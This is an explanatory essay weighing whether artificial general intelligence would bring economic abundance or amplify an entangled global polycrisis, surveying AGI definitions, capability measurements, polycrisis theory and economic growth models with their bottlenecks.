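# AGI: path to abundance or amplifier of global crises?

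## What AGI and polycrisis mean, and who disagrees about them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive or economically valuable work. A polycrisis is a set of crises in several global systems, such as finance, food and climate, whose causes have become entangled, so that together they do different and usually greater harm than they would separately. The term "AGI" comes from a small circle of computer scientists around 2000, and "polycrisis" comes from French social theory of the 1990s. Economists, historians, philosophers and AI developers now disagree about whether AGI would bring material abundance or worsen crises that already reinforce one another.

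Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Someone who thinks AGI arrived in 2023 and someone who thinks it is decades away mean different things by the term. Similarly, some people see war, debt and extreme weather as a polycrisis, a system of connected problems, while others see unrelated problems that happen to coincide.

### Definitions of AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a little-noticed 1997 paper on military technology. Around 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed the same phrase as a book title. The book's contributors felt that "artificial intelligence" had been reduced to chess programs and spam filters, and they wanted a name for the original ambition, a machine with the general abilities of a person. A few years later Gubrud pointed out in an online discussion that he had used the phrase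 first, as Legg recalls in Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese technology-press essay on why people still hesitate to call the newest models AGI.

Generality and skill are separate. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, concludes that those early models were already AGI, because a system that has mastered language can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, disagrees. He thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do, from far less reading, whereas today's models need most of the internet.

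The AI companies' definitions matter more to the dispute over abundance, because they tie AGI to consequences. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, identifies three conditions in this definition: a wide range of work, performance above the human level, and a high degree of autonomy. The definition does not require consciousness or humanlike thought. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he describes this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate across most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks at a time, and runs in millions of copies at many times human speed. Google DeepMind prefers a scale to a threshold, and its researchers grade systems in five levels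 by performance and generality. They also divide general ability into ten cognitive faculties for testing.

These definitions lead to different expectations. OpenAI's concerns the labour market. Once a system met it, employers could in principle do without people for most paid work, and the first effects would appear in wages. Much of the worry about jobs relies on something like this definition. Amodei's is more about research, and much of the case for abundance relies on something like it. A system could meet his definition while nurses and plumbers worked much as before, and the early effects would appear in laboratories.

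How loosely the term is used became clear in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." He had also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he had called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes these remarks as an admission that AGI is now a marketing term. The term once had legal force as a trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Within days of the release, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man specified a definition, test or standard of evidence.

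### Where AI stands in December 2026

Test results are more reliable evidence of AI capability than announcements, but they vary widely between tests. 吴 compares Astra's score of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, with its 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to ordinary office work.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses such performance in human working time. It measures how long skilled people take to complete a large set of mostly software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model's predicted success rate is 50%. A model with a ten-hour horizon should complete about half the tasks that take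 an expert ten hours, though it may work on them for much less time.

When Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, the leading models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

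The pace of improvement in these time horizons is better established than their level. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the calculation to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used data from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. By this analysis, the increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both appear as tenfold gains on the chart.

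A 50% success rate is also a low standard for an employer. According to Huxiu, Astra's horizon fell from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required reliability rose from 50% to 80%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from OpenAI and Google on AI performance inside those companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This comparison does not undermine METR's measurements on its own tasks, but it gives strong reason to doubt that a 12-hour horizon means Astra can replace a day and a half of somebody's work.

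Judgment is the other weak spot. Developers can train a model intensively on mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers, but they have no such check for choosing a research direction. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, approved leave without question and lost $62,000 in its first four months, which Huxiu lists among the reasons for caution.

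Whether AGI exists in December 2026 depends on the definition used. It has existed for years under Agüera y Arcas's definition but does not yet exist under the one in OpenAI's Charter, since current systems do not outperform people at *most* valuable work with high autonomy. Amodei's "powerful AI" falls between the two, and parts of his description are already true in mathematics and programming. The evidence does show fast improvement in intellectual work whose results can be checked, which is enough to make the consequences a practical question.

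### How "polycrisis" travelled

The French theorists Edgar Morin and Anne-Brigitte Kern introduced the word "polycrisis" in 1993. They argued that the vital problem of the age was the way problems, antagonisms and uncontrolled processes were connected, rather than any single threat. In the 2010s Jean-Claude Juncker, then president of the European Commission, used the word to describe Europe's simultaneous migration, financial and Brexit crises. The economic historian Adam Tooze brought it to a far larger audience with a *Financial Times* column in 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had hit economies still recovering from Covid-19. In a passage quoted in *Capitalism and the polycrisis* (Palley, 2026), Tooze wrote that separate shocks interact until their combined effect is "even more overwhelming than the sum of the parts."

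"Polycrisis" was widely used at the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2023, and *Time* magazine called it "the buzzword of the day", as Mark, Holder and colleagues (2025) recall in *Understanding polycrisis*.

Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues, a group centred on the Cascade Institute in Canada, had meanwhile tried to give polycrisis a usable meaning. They define a global polycrisis as "the causal entanglement of crises in multiple global systems" that significantly worsens humanity's prospects. Simultaneous crises count only if each affects the others. They distinguish polycrisis, which is harm already under way, from systemic risk, the possibility that a whole system will break down. They also distinguish it from existential risk, which could come from a single asteroid. A polycrisis always involves several crises, and it may cause a long decline in the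 quality of life without killing a large share of humanity.

### Stress, trigger, crisis

The Cascade group's model begins with one system. Stresses are slow pressures, such as rising debt, inequality or warming, that build up over years and weaken whatever normally keeps the system steady. A trigger is a fast event, often local and hard to predict. The group pictures the system as a ball rolling in a basin. Stresses make the basin shallower, so a push from a trigger that the ball would once have rolled back from can now send it over the rim. The crisis is the period after the ball leaves one basin and before it settles in another.

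The financial crisis of 2008 fits the pattern well. The stresses had built up over years as banks traded opaque securities that rested on overvalued housing. The banks held so many of the same assets that they were all exposed to the same losses. The trigger was the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008, after which defaults spread. Central banks then rescued large commercial banks, cut interest rates sharply and put large amounts of money into the economy. The crisis ended, but the world economy settled into a new state of weak demand, low growth and exceptionally low interest rates, which lasted until the pandemic.

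A system can settle without recovering. If the ball rolls back into its old basin and the stresses remain, another crisis is likely. The ball can also settle in a deep basin that causes great harm. Slavery and imperialism, for example, caused immense suffering for centuries because they were stable. Some fears about AGI are of this kind, such as a dictatorship that AI makes permanent. Once settled, that dictatorship would not count as a crisis in this model, so anyone who uses the model to judge AGI has to consider where the ball ends up as well as how violently it moves.

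Mark and colleagues accept the distinction between stresses and triggers but object to the idea of equilibrium, because societies and ecosystems never stop changing. They also disagree with the Cascade group's view that a crisis begins when the harm begins, and define it instead as a period of high and usually rising risk in which someone must make difficult decisions. Their example is the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which the feared destruction never came. Under the Cascade definition, a danger from AI becomes a crisis only after it has hurt many people, whereas under the other definition governments could already be in an AI crisis while they still have time to choose what to do.

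### How a crisis in one system reaches another

Three kinds of link turn separate crises into a polycrisis. Common stresses weaken several systems at once. An ageing population, for example, raises demand for healthcare while shrinking the workforce that pays for it. In a domino effect, a crisis in one system adds to the stresses on another or triggers a crisis there, and the influence runs only one way. Covid-19 deepened inequality, and government spending on the pandemic response helped set off inflation. In a feedback across systems, a change in one system affects another, which then affects the first. Economic turmoil creates grievances that bring nationalist strongmen to power. They cut their countries off from trade and cooperation, which makes the turmoil worse, and then blame foreigners for it. Feedbacks can also dampen a disturbance, as when falling prices correct an overvalued market.

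The Cascade group's case for these links consists largely of worked examples. The group concedes that the mechanisms are still poorly understood, even where a single risk, such as climate change, is understood well. The best-known maps of connected risks, which the World Economic Forum publishes each year, are based on surveys of business leaders and other experts. They show which risks people expect to see together, but don't establish that one causes another. The Cascade group also lists AI among the forces now transforming global systems and calls its implications unclear, which leaves open whether AI would add to the stresses or relieve them.

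### Objections to the idea

The complaint that polycrisis is a buzzword is partly justified. Mark and colleagues report the criticism that people see connections between events that have little to do with one another. A causal definition answers the charge that the term is empty, because it excludes mere coincidence and gives researchers something to test. It helps less with measurement, because the Cascade group deliberately leaves the threshold of harm vague, and without a threshold nobody can say when a polycrisis has started or finished. Mark and colleagues also report a rival idea, "polysolutions", in which the response to one crisis eases others and disasters prompt invention and cooperation. The model doesn't rule these out. Believers in abundance could describe AGI as the largest polysolution, a single technology that makes energy, medicine and food cheaper together.

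Andreas Kluth, a newspaper columnist, objected in 2023 that crises have always overlapped and need no new name. The Cascade group agrees that crises have overlapped before. It counts the oil shocks and stagflation of the 1970s as an earlier polycrisis, and the entangled financial, oil and food crises of 2008–09 as another. But it argues that the world is now more densely connected and the planet is in worse condition. The value of world merchandise trade grew twelvefold between 1980 and 2022, at current prices, and pressure on the Earth's physical systems now has no precedent in human history. Earth scientists track nine "planetary boundaries", limits within which human societies can operate safely. They judged six to be beyond the safe range in 2023 and seven in 2025. This is a good argument that a shock can now travel further and faster, but a weaker one that the total harm must be greater,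 since the same connections carry vaccines, grain and credit.

A more fundamental criticism comes from the left. The development economist Farwa Sial argued in 2023 that the word "polycrisis" hides the capitalist interests at the root of the crises, and the economist Thomas Palley made the case at length in July 2026. Palley attributes to Tooze, and to liberals generally, a "bad apples" view in which the crises have separate causes and happen to aggravate one another. In his own "bad barrel" view, a single system produces them all. He names six crises: economic instability and stagnation, inequality, AI and robotics, a drift towards "proto-fascism", American militarism, and ecological breakdown.

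Palley traces the polycrisis to the pursuit of profit. In his account, firms raise profits by accumulating capital, enlarging their markets, increasing productivity and taking a larger share of income from workers, but these efforts conflict. A smaller share for workers weakens demand and shrinks the market, as does labour-saving technology if it creates unemployment. Credit booms and military spending delay the resulting crisis but make it worse. The pursuit of profit also leads firms to exploit nature wherever they can and to resist paying for the damage. On this account, AI is part of the polycrisis from the start. Palley expects it to raise inequality by lowering the wage share, feed an arms race, increase the ecological burden through data centres, and give governments and corporations new means of surveillance. He acknowledges that technology also raises productivity and can raise wages,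 but he expects it to be biased against workers because capitalists control innovation.

One reply is that the Cascade model already has room for this. Its proponents blame free-market policy for making the world economy more uniform and more tightly connected, and they could include capitalism as a common stress behind many crises. Palley would find that too mild, because treating capitalism as one stress among several leads to piecemeal repairs. But he does not supply the evidence his stronger claim needs. Capitalism is centuries old, so its presence alone cannot explain why so many crises have surfaced together now. Palley answers that neoliberalism, the turn towards free markets after 1980, sped up a process already under way, but this explanation depends largely on a particular policy era rather than on capitalism as such. He also does not systematically compare capitalist economies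 with others, such as the Soviet Union, whose planners drained most of the Aral Sea.

Palley is more persuasive in his reply to the optimists. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that the world has become much better, and Palley agrees that it has in material terms. But past progress does not show that the system that produced it is free of growing dangers. Palley also cites the Easterlin paradox, the idea, named after the economist Richard Easterlin, that growth beyond a certain level of income seems to bring a country little extra happiness. In recent work he cites, higher income raised happiness only in the poorest quarter of countries, while in the rest health provision, unemployment support and strong safety nets raised it. Economists still dispute the paradox. If it holds even roughly, a large rise in output from AGI would not by itself bring the well-being people associate with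 "abundance", and much would depend on how societies used the gains.

### Four positions

Both sides of the argument use macro-historical scenarios. A scenario is a consistent account of how the future could go, written to explore consequences rather than to forecast. A macro-historical scenario covers whole societies over decades or longer, and explains change mainly through large forces such as growth, energy, population and the strength of states, rather than through individual leaders and companies. A story about which laboratory builds AGI first is not macro-historical, though it may be the beginning of a scenario that is. The evidence for macro-historical scenarios comes from earlier transformations, above all the Industrial Revolution. There are few such cases, and each differs from AGI in important ways, so the choice of precedent can determine the conclusion in advance.

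Believers in abundance, including Amodei in his prominent essays, expect AGI to speed up science and production so much that disease, poverty and scarcity decline within years or decades. Those who fear amplified crisis, such as the philosopher Adam Bales with his polycrisis threat model, expect AI to make existing crises larger and connect them more closely, even if it never starts a new one. Advocates of slow diffusion, who see AI as a "normal technology", think its effects will take decades to spread, as electricity's did, because of institutions, regulation and the effort of reorganising work. A fourth group thinks that whether AGI brings abundance or crisis depends on how governments, firms and citizens manage the transition, including who owns the systems and who receives the income.

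These groups overlap. The abundance and amplified-crisis camps can agree that capable AI will spread quickly and disagree only about its effects on a society under strain. Advocates of slow diffusion reject the premise that it will spread quickly. People in the fourth group can take either side on speed, since a slow transition may still go badly and a fast one may go well if institutions are ready.

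## Why AGI might speed up economic growth

The case for abundance starts from the standard view in economics that long-run growth comes from new ideas. Unlike a tractor, an idea can serve any number of people at the same time, so someone has to discover a vaccine or a sorting algorithm only once. Better ideas raise output, and a richer society can pay for more research, which produces more ideas. For most of history, higher output also fed more people, some of whom had new ideas.

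Industrialisation broke the connection between output and population. As families grew richer, they had fewer children, a change demographers call the demographic transition. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this helps explain why world output grew faster and faster over the last 10,000 years, yet income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for the last 150. AGI could restore the connection, because firms could buy computers to do research instead of waiting a generation for people to grow up and train. The number of human scientists would no longer limit research. Davidson calls growth "explosive" when gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, rises by more than 30% a year.

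### A simple model of the loop

Several recent models of AI and growth descend from one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets it out in a form that leads directly to AI. If A is the level of technology and S is research effort, the growth rate of technology is

g = δ · A^(−β) · S^λ

Here δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ measures the returns to effort and is normally at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find once people have found the easy ones. If β is 1, the growth rate that a fixed research staff can achieve halves each time technology doubles. Growth therefore fades unless the staff grows, and human societies have kept it going by adding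 researchers.

Now suppose that AI does the research and that A measures how efficiently AI software uses its chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so S rises in proportion to A. With the stock of chips constant and absorbed into δ, the equation becomes

g = δ · A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. The table shows both cases, and the case where the two are equal, with growth starting at 2% a year. It lists the level of technology, with the growth rate in parentheses.

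| Years from the start | λ − β = 0.5 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |
| 50 | 4 (4%) | 2.7 (2%) | 2.3 (1.3%) |
| 90 | 100 (20%) | 6.0 (2%) | 3.6 (1.1%) |

With an exponent of 0.5, the growth rate doubles every time technology quadruples, and the formula reaches infinity in year 100. With an exponent of −0.5, technology keeps improving but ever more slowly. The timing depends on the starting growth rate. If AI software began by improving at 50% a year, the formula with an exponent of 0.5 would reach infinity after four years instead of 100.

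Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects growth to become literally infinite. Something the equation leaves out, such as a physical limit, would take over first, though the formula could still describe much of the growth before then. He also shows that accelerating growth need not become infinite even in theory. If the speed of improvement is proportional to A multiplied by its own logarithm, growth outruns every exponential curve but remains finite at every date. Each generation of AI also takes time, because a system has to exist before it can help build its successor. If that time has a fixed minimum, the curve can become very steep but never vertical.

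Another gap in the model is that it multiplies AI workers without making them more capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates gains in efficiency from gains in capability, and a lasting acceleration needs both. Efficiency gains act like population growth among AI researchers. Without them, the AI workforce stays the same size and cannot sustain even exponential growth. Without gains in capability, some research tasks stay with humans, who eventually become the limiting factor.

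Nobody has a reliable value of λ or β for AI research, so researchers rely on judgment for now. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper on AI that improves AI, leaves an empirical estimate of the condition for self-sustaining acceleration to future work. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the odds that a feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for AI that improves software, 65% for AI that improves chip technology, and 80% for AI that expands chip production. On the software estimate, λ − β is about as likely to be positive as negative.

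### Has growth been accelerating all along?

Population history offers a way to test the loop between people and ideas. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) assumed that more people produce more ideas and that, before modern times, technology limited how many people the land could support. Together these assumptions imply that doubling the population should double its growth rate. Kremer found this pattern over most of history since one million BC. He also compared societies that had no possible contact and found that those with larger initial populations later had faster technological change and population growth. This comparison is valuable because it tests the idea on several separate societies instead of a single world population.

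World population growth has accelerated, though not smoothly, according to figures in a paper by the economic historian Brad DeLong on the Equitable Growth website. Growth averaged 0.12% a year in the last thousand years BC, when population rose from 50 to 170 million. It slowed to about 0.04% a year between the years 1 and 1000, when population rose to 265 million. Growth averaged 0.2% a year between 1500 and 1750 and 0.5% over the following century.

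In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson modelled economic history as a few periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the one before, rather than as Kremer's single curve. He fitted the model to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Output doubled about every 230,000 years among hunters, every 860 years among farmers, and every 15 years under industry. In the version Hanson prefers, which allows old and new ways of life to complement each other, the doubling times are 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. The average error was below 2%, against 10% for the best single accelerating curve, on which output became infinite in 2004.

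Hanson then asked what another step of similar size would look like. In his preferred version, the economy would double about every one to two weeks. The calculation uses only three earlier jumps, one of which is the change from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human output. The same version has industry, doubling every 6.3 years (about 12% growth a year), becoming the larger part of the economy around 2020. The world economy grows far more slowly than that. Hanson attributed the gap to a long, slow transition, but that kind of explanation makes the model hard to test.

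In a 2020 study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, David Roodman returned to the smooth curve with a model that lets random shocks push output off its path. The growth rate depends on output raised to a power, just as g depends on A in the equation above. He estimated the power at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC, close to the accelerating case in the table. Davidson reports in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model, projected forward, gives a 50% chance of annual growth of 30% or more by 2043. He treats that date with caution because growth stopped accelerating around 1880. In the models he finds most plausible, growth explodes only if extra output leads to more people, or to something that can do their work. Roodman says the economy could also implode, through environmental damage or an AI disaster, and thinks a mixture of explosion and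 implosion is more likely.

All of this depends on knowing how many people were alive in the distant past. Ben Garfinkel (2020) reviewed the sources in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and concluded that most of the early figures are extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel accepts that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but finds almost nothing to suggest that the rise continued an older trend. A one-off transition fits the evidence at least as well. He adds that Kremer's model probably overstates how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times.

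A small error in early population estimates can greatly change estimated growth. If the population in the year 1 was about 255 million, one and a half times the usual estimate, it barely grew over the next thousand years.

A comment on Garfinkel's essay accepts that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but still argues that growth accelerated continuously. It argues that a model with three separate growth periods should fit better than a single curve whether or not it is true, because it has more adjustable numbers. It adds that the three-period model fits badly after 1500, when the records are best and growth clearly sped up over several centuries.

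Garfinkel is right about the ancient data, and the reply is right that discarding them does not prove that growth came in jumps. But this dispute matters less for AGI than it first appears. A smooth curve would suggest that acceleration is normal and the last 150 years are an interruption, while a series of jumps would suggest that growth rates can rise many times over when production changes fundamentally, as they did after 1750. In either case, anyone who expects another acceleration has to show that AI can supply what is now missing, which ancient population figures cannot establish.

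### Bottlenecks

Suppose a project takes 100 days and machines can speed up 90 of them. If the machines do their part ten times faster, the project takes 19 days. If they do it a hundred times faster, it takes about 11, and with infinitely fast machines it still takes 10. When nothing can speed up 10% of the work, the whole project can go at most ten times faster.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in a 2017 paper. According to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they find that AI could in principle take over the generation of ideas and send growth to infinity, but that the sectors hardest to improve keep growth bounded. The mechanism is Baumol's cost disease. Whatever machines do well becomes cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, and the parts that improve slowly come to make up most of the economy. In *A.I. and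 Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls these parts "weak links". For example, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. In the journal version of the essay, he notes that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) tries to measure how much weak links limit output. It models the economy as a collection of essential tasks. The key parameter is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If it is 1 or above, infinite output of a single task would make total output infinite, but if it is below 1, the scarce tasks limit total output. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3.

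Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, and they estimate that GDP would rise by 2% or less if AI performed all software tasks with infinite productivity. If AI did the same for all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, output would rise by 18%. The 18% figure is sensitive to the elasticity. At 0.5 the gain is 50%, and at 0.75 output more than triples. The calculation holds the rest of the economy constant, so it leaves out what displaced office workers would go on to produce.

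Over decades the set of automated tasks grows, and Jones and Tonetti estimate that this is where most past growth came from. If American firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth in private business up to 2023 would have disappeared, even with better and better machines for the old tasks. They then let automation speed up research, which leads to more automation, and run the model forward in two versions:

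- If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth rises slowly to 2.5% a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been with constant growth.
- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

In the slower version, whether people keep 3% of tasks forever or machines eventually take them all makes little difference to growth for 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines take every task, but if people keep their 3%, it ends up at half a percent a year, the assumed rate at which people themselves improve.

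For these projections, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when firms automated them, a step they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the estimated lead of machines over workers in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The computer-industry version also begins with growth of 4.2%, about double the actual rate. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its numbers have already changed. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a July reply to a later version, gives 13% as that version's fastest growth rate for 2040. The reply's own forecast is at least 30% by then, because its author expects automation to come sooner than Jones does.

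In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) add a second feedback loop to the simple model and find far more dramatic growth. Advances in one field of research help other fields, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation that follows recent trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of research elsewhere makes output become infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not change the result as long as task automation advances fast enough.

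For Jones and Tonetti, growth explodes only once machines have taken over the last weak links, the tasks that hold back the rest of production. Davidson and colleagues need only modest automation outside software, as long as further tasks are automated soon after. Much therefore depends on the assumed pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti base theirs on seventy years of American industry, which includes nothing like AGI, while Davidson and colleagues base theirs on AI software, which has never had to do work such as rewiring buildings or looking after young children. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the gap between economists and AI executives to this disagreement about weak links.

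Weak links may also delay the benefits of AI more than its dangers. Jones points out that an economy needs nearly all its links to improve before growth accelerates sharply, while an attacker has to break only one. A bad actor could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before the same AI had raised GDP much.

### From half a point to 30% a year

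Official forecasts are much closer to the weak-links scenario. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, Kristalina Georgieva (2026), head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), says AI could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade. She says technological transformations "rarely happen overnight" because businesses, workers and consumers have to adapt first. Academic estimates fall on both sides of hers. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over ten years. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year.

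Over ten years, an extra half a percentage point of growth a year would leave output about 5% higher than otherwise, while growth of 30% a year would make the economy almost fourteen times as large. These are estimates of different things, as the conditions in the table show.

| Source | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Less than 0.1 point a year of extra productivity growth | Next ten years |
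| Georgieva | About 0.5 point a year of extra growth | Next ten years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 point a year of extra productivity growth | Next ten years |
| Jones and Tonetti, slower version | Total growth of 2.5% by 2075 | AI continues past automation |
| Jones and Tonetti, faster version | Total growth of almost 10% by 2040 | All machines improve as computers have |
| Davidson and colleagues | Infinite output within six years | Full automation of software research and 5% automation of other research |

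Georgieva's figure is a plausible guide to the effects of AI that helps people with their existing jobs, but a poor guide to those of AGI as OpenAI's Charter defines it, which could do most of those jobs itself. In a survey of the theory, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise growth dramatically across a wide range of models. Automating research would speed up that transformation but might not be enough to cause it. An AI that met Amodei's definition of powerful AI could therefore make discoveries rapidly while the economy grew at about its usual rate, until robots could turn the discoveries into houses, meals and hospital care. Even then, energy and materials might limit growth.

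*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who weighed twelve arguments for and against explosive growth and gave even odds, with a great deal of uncertainty, that AI would cause it by 2100. Economic models have no track record that could reduce this uncertainty. *GATE* (2025), which presents a model of AI automation and the economy, says the field still lacks comparisons between models' past performance and their predictions.

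### How far AI already speeds up AI research

Researchers can already test whether AI is able to take over AI research. If it is, the software loop could start while the rest of the economy is still adapting. METR's finding that AI completes increasingly long programming tasks suggests that AI may be moving in this direction, but research involves more than programming. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, published in June 2026, divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. The ratings are the staff's own judgments, but the list could help show which tasks are becoming bottlenecks.

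AI is already strong at improving things that a computer can time or score. *An apple-picking model for AI R&D* describes a system called TTT-Discover, which made a piece of chip code used in the protein-folding program AlphaFold more than 15% faster than the best human versions. The engineers who had set the task said its strategy resembled that of the best humans but was "executed better". The post also describes a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Four recent improvements are credited partly to AI in the contest's records. People made the deeper advances, including a new training method called Muon, which cut the training time by 21%.

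Deciding what to try and judging the results are more central to research, but a computer cannot easily score either. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that benchmarks of AI research cover only narrow tasks with checkable results. In its two case studies of more open-ended work, AI agents were given the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and the researchers who had written that paper graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, but models show the same weakness when they judge research plans. In Anthropic's TASTE test, models see 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and have to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. The best model matched those preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77%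 for human researchers and about 50% for guessing.

If people still have to choose the questions and judge the answers, and this takes up 10% of research time, AI can make research at most ten times faster, as in the project example. That would still fit a decade of progress into a year. But it would not start the self-sustaining loop, because the human share of the work would not shrink as the software improved. People may have to keep more than a tenth of the work for now, since the agents in the two case studies could handle the engineering but not the open-ended question behind it.

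## How abundance is supposed to become a better society

Believers in abundance expect AI to speed up discovery, discoveries to make goods and services cheaper, the cheaper goods to reach most of the world, and people who live longer and more securely to find less to fight about. Each step depends on its own assumptions, and faster research and a larger economy would not by themselves make a society better.

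| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Faster discovery | Science lacks skilled thinking more than it lacks experiments, data or time |
| Cheaper goods and services | Savings reach buyers, and chips, energy and materials do not become the new shortage |
| Wide distribution | Markets, governments or charities serve people who can pay little, and those people accept the help |
| Better lives and calmer politics | Hardship causes much of today's conflict, so relieving it calms people down |

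If each step had an 80% chance of working once the previous one had, the whole chain would have a 41% chance. The 80% is only an illustration, and a step can also partly succeed. A malaria vaccine that reached half of Africa would save many lives even if politics stayed as bitter as ever.

OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) describes abundance as more capable AI for more people at lower cost, and predicts that more work will become worth doing as useful intelligence gets cheaper. This is plausible for software, where skilled thinking is most of the cost. In medicine, a new drug's price depends on its patent as well as the cost of finding it, so the patent owner may keep much of the saving from cheaper research.

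### A century of medicine in ten years

*Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay, gives the most detailed version of the case. It assumes that "powerful AI" already exists, and Amodei asks what it could do in the next five to ten years. For any particular task, he considers how much extra intelligence would help, since it may add little when something else is scarce, just as more pilots add little to an air force that has run out of planes. He rejects both the idea that powerful AI would transform the world within days and the idea that social obstacles and missing data would make it nearly useless.

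He lists five limits on what intelligence can speed up:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Experiments on cells, animals and people take time, and many have to follow one another.
- **Data.** Physicists have plenty of theories about particles but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a far better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
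- **People.** Laws, habits and governments hold back technologies that work, such as nuclear power.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects AI to get around much of the effect of these limits over time, except for physical laws, for instance by developing laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals.

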